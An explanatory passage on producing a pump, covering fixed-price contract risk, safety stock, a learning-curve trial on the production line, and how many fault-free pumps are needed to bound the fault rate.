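Under a fixed price, the factory has to predict how fast its crew will learn. It will charge for that risk and may try to recover its losses by overcharging for design changes, so the company's buyer still has to think about what the factory wants. The buyer also has to decide how long a delay to prepare for. Covering a six-week delay takes a stock of about 230 pumps. The design system needs only that target and the list of approved sources, and it can help by choosing catalogue parts that several firms make.

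For the trial, the factory should build perhaps 50 pumps on the real line with its ordinary crew. The early pumps will take longer than 300 seconds, so the reviewer has to allow for practice. If pumps around the 25th take 415 seconds and those around the 50th take 353, each doubling of the number built cuts the time by 15%, and the crew should reach 300 seconds at about the hundredth pump. If the time levels off at 400 seconds, something is missing from the table, and an engineer should find out which operations are slow. A 20% error in the 300 seconds would cost only 60 cents a pump at $36 an hour, or $1,200 a year, so it isn't worth spending much to refine the estimate.

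Fifty pumps are too few to rule out rare mistakes. Even if none has a fault, the true fault rate could be as high as 5.8%, or 116 pumps a year. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% would take 299 pumps without a fault. For a fault that a leak test can detect, such as a backwards seal, testing every pump is simpler.
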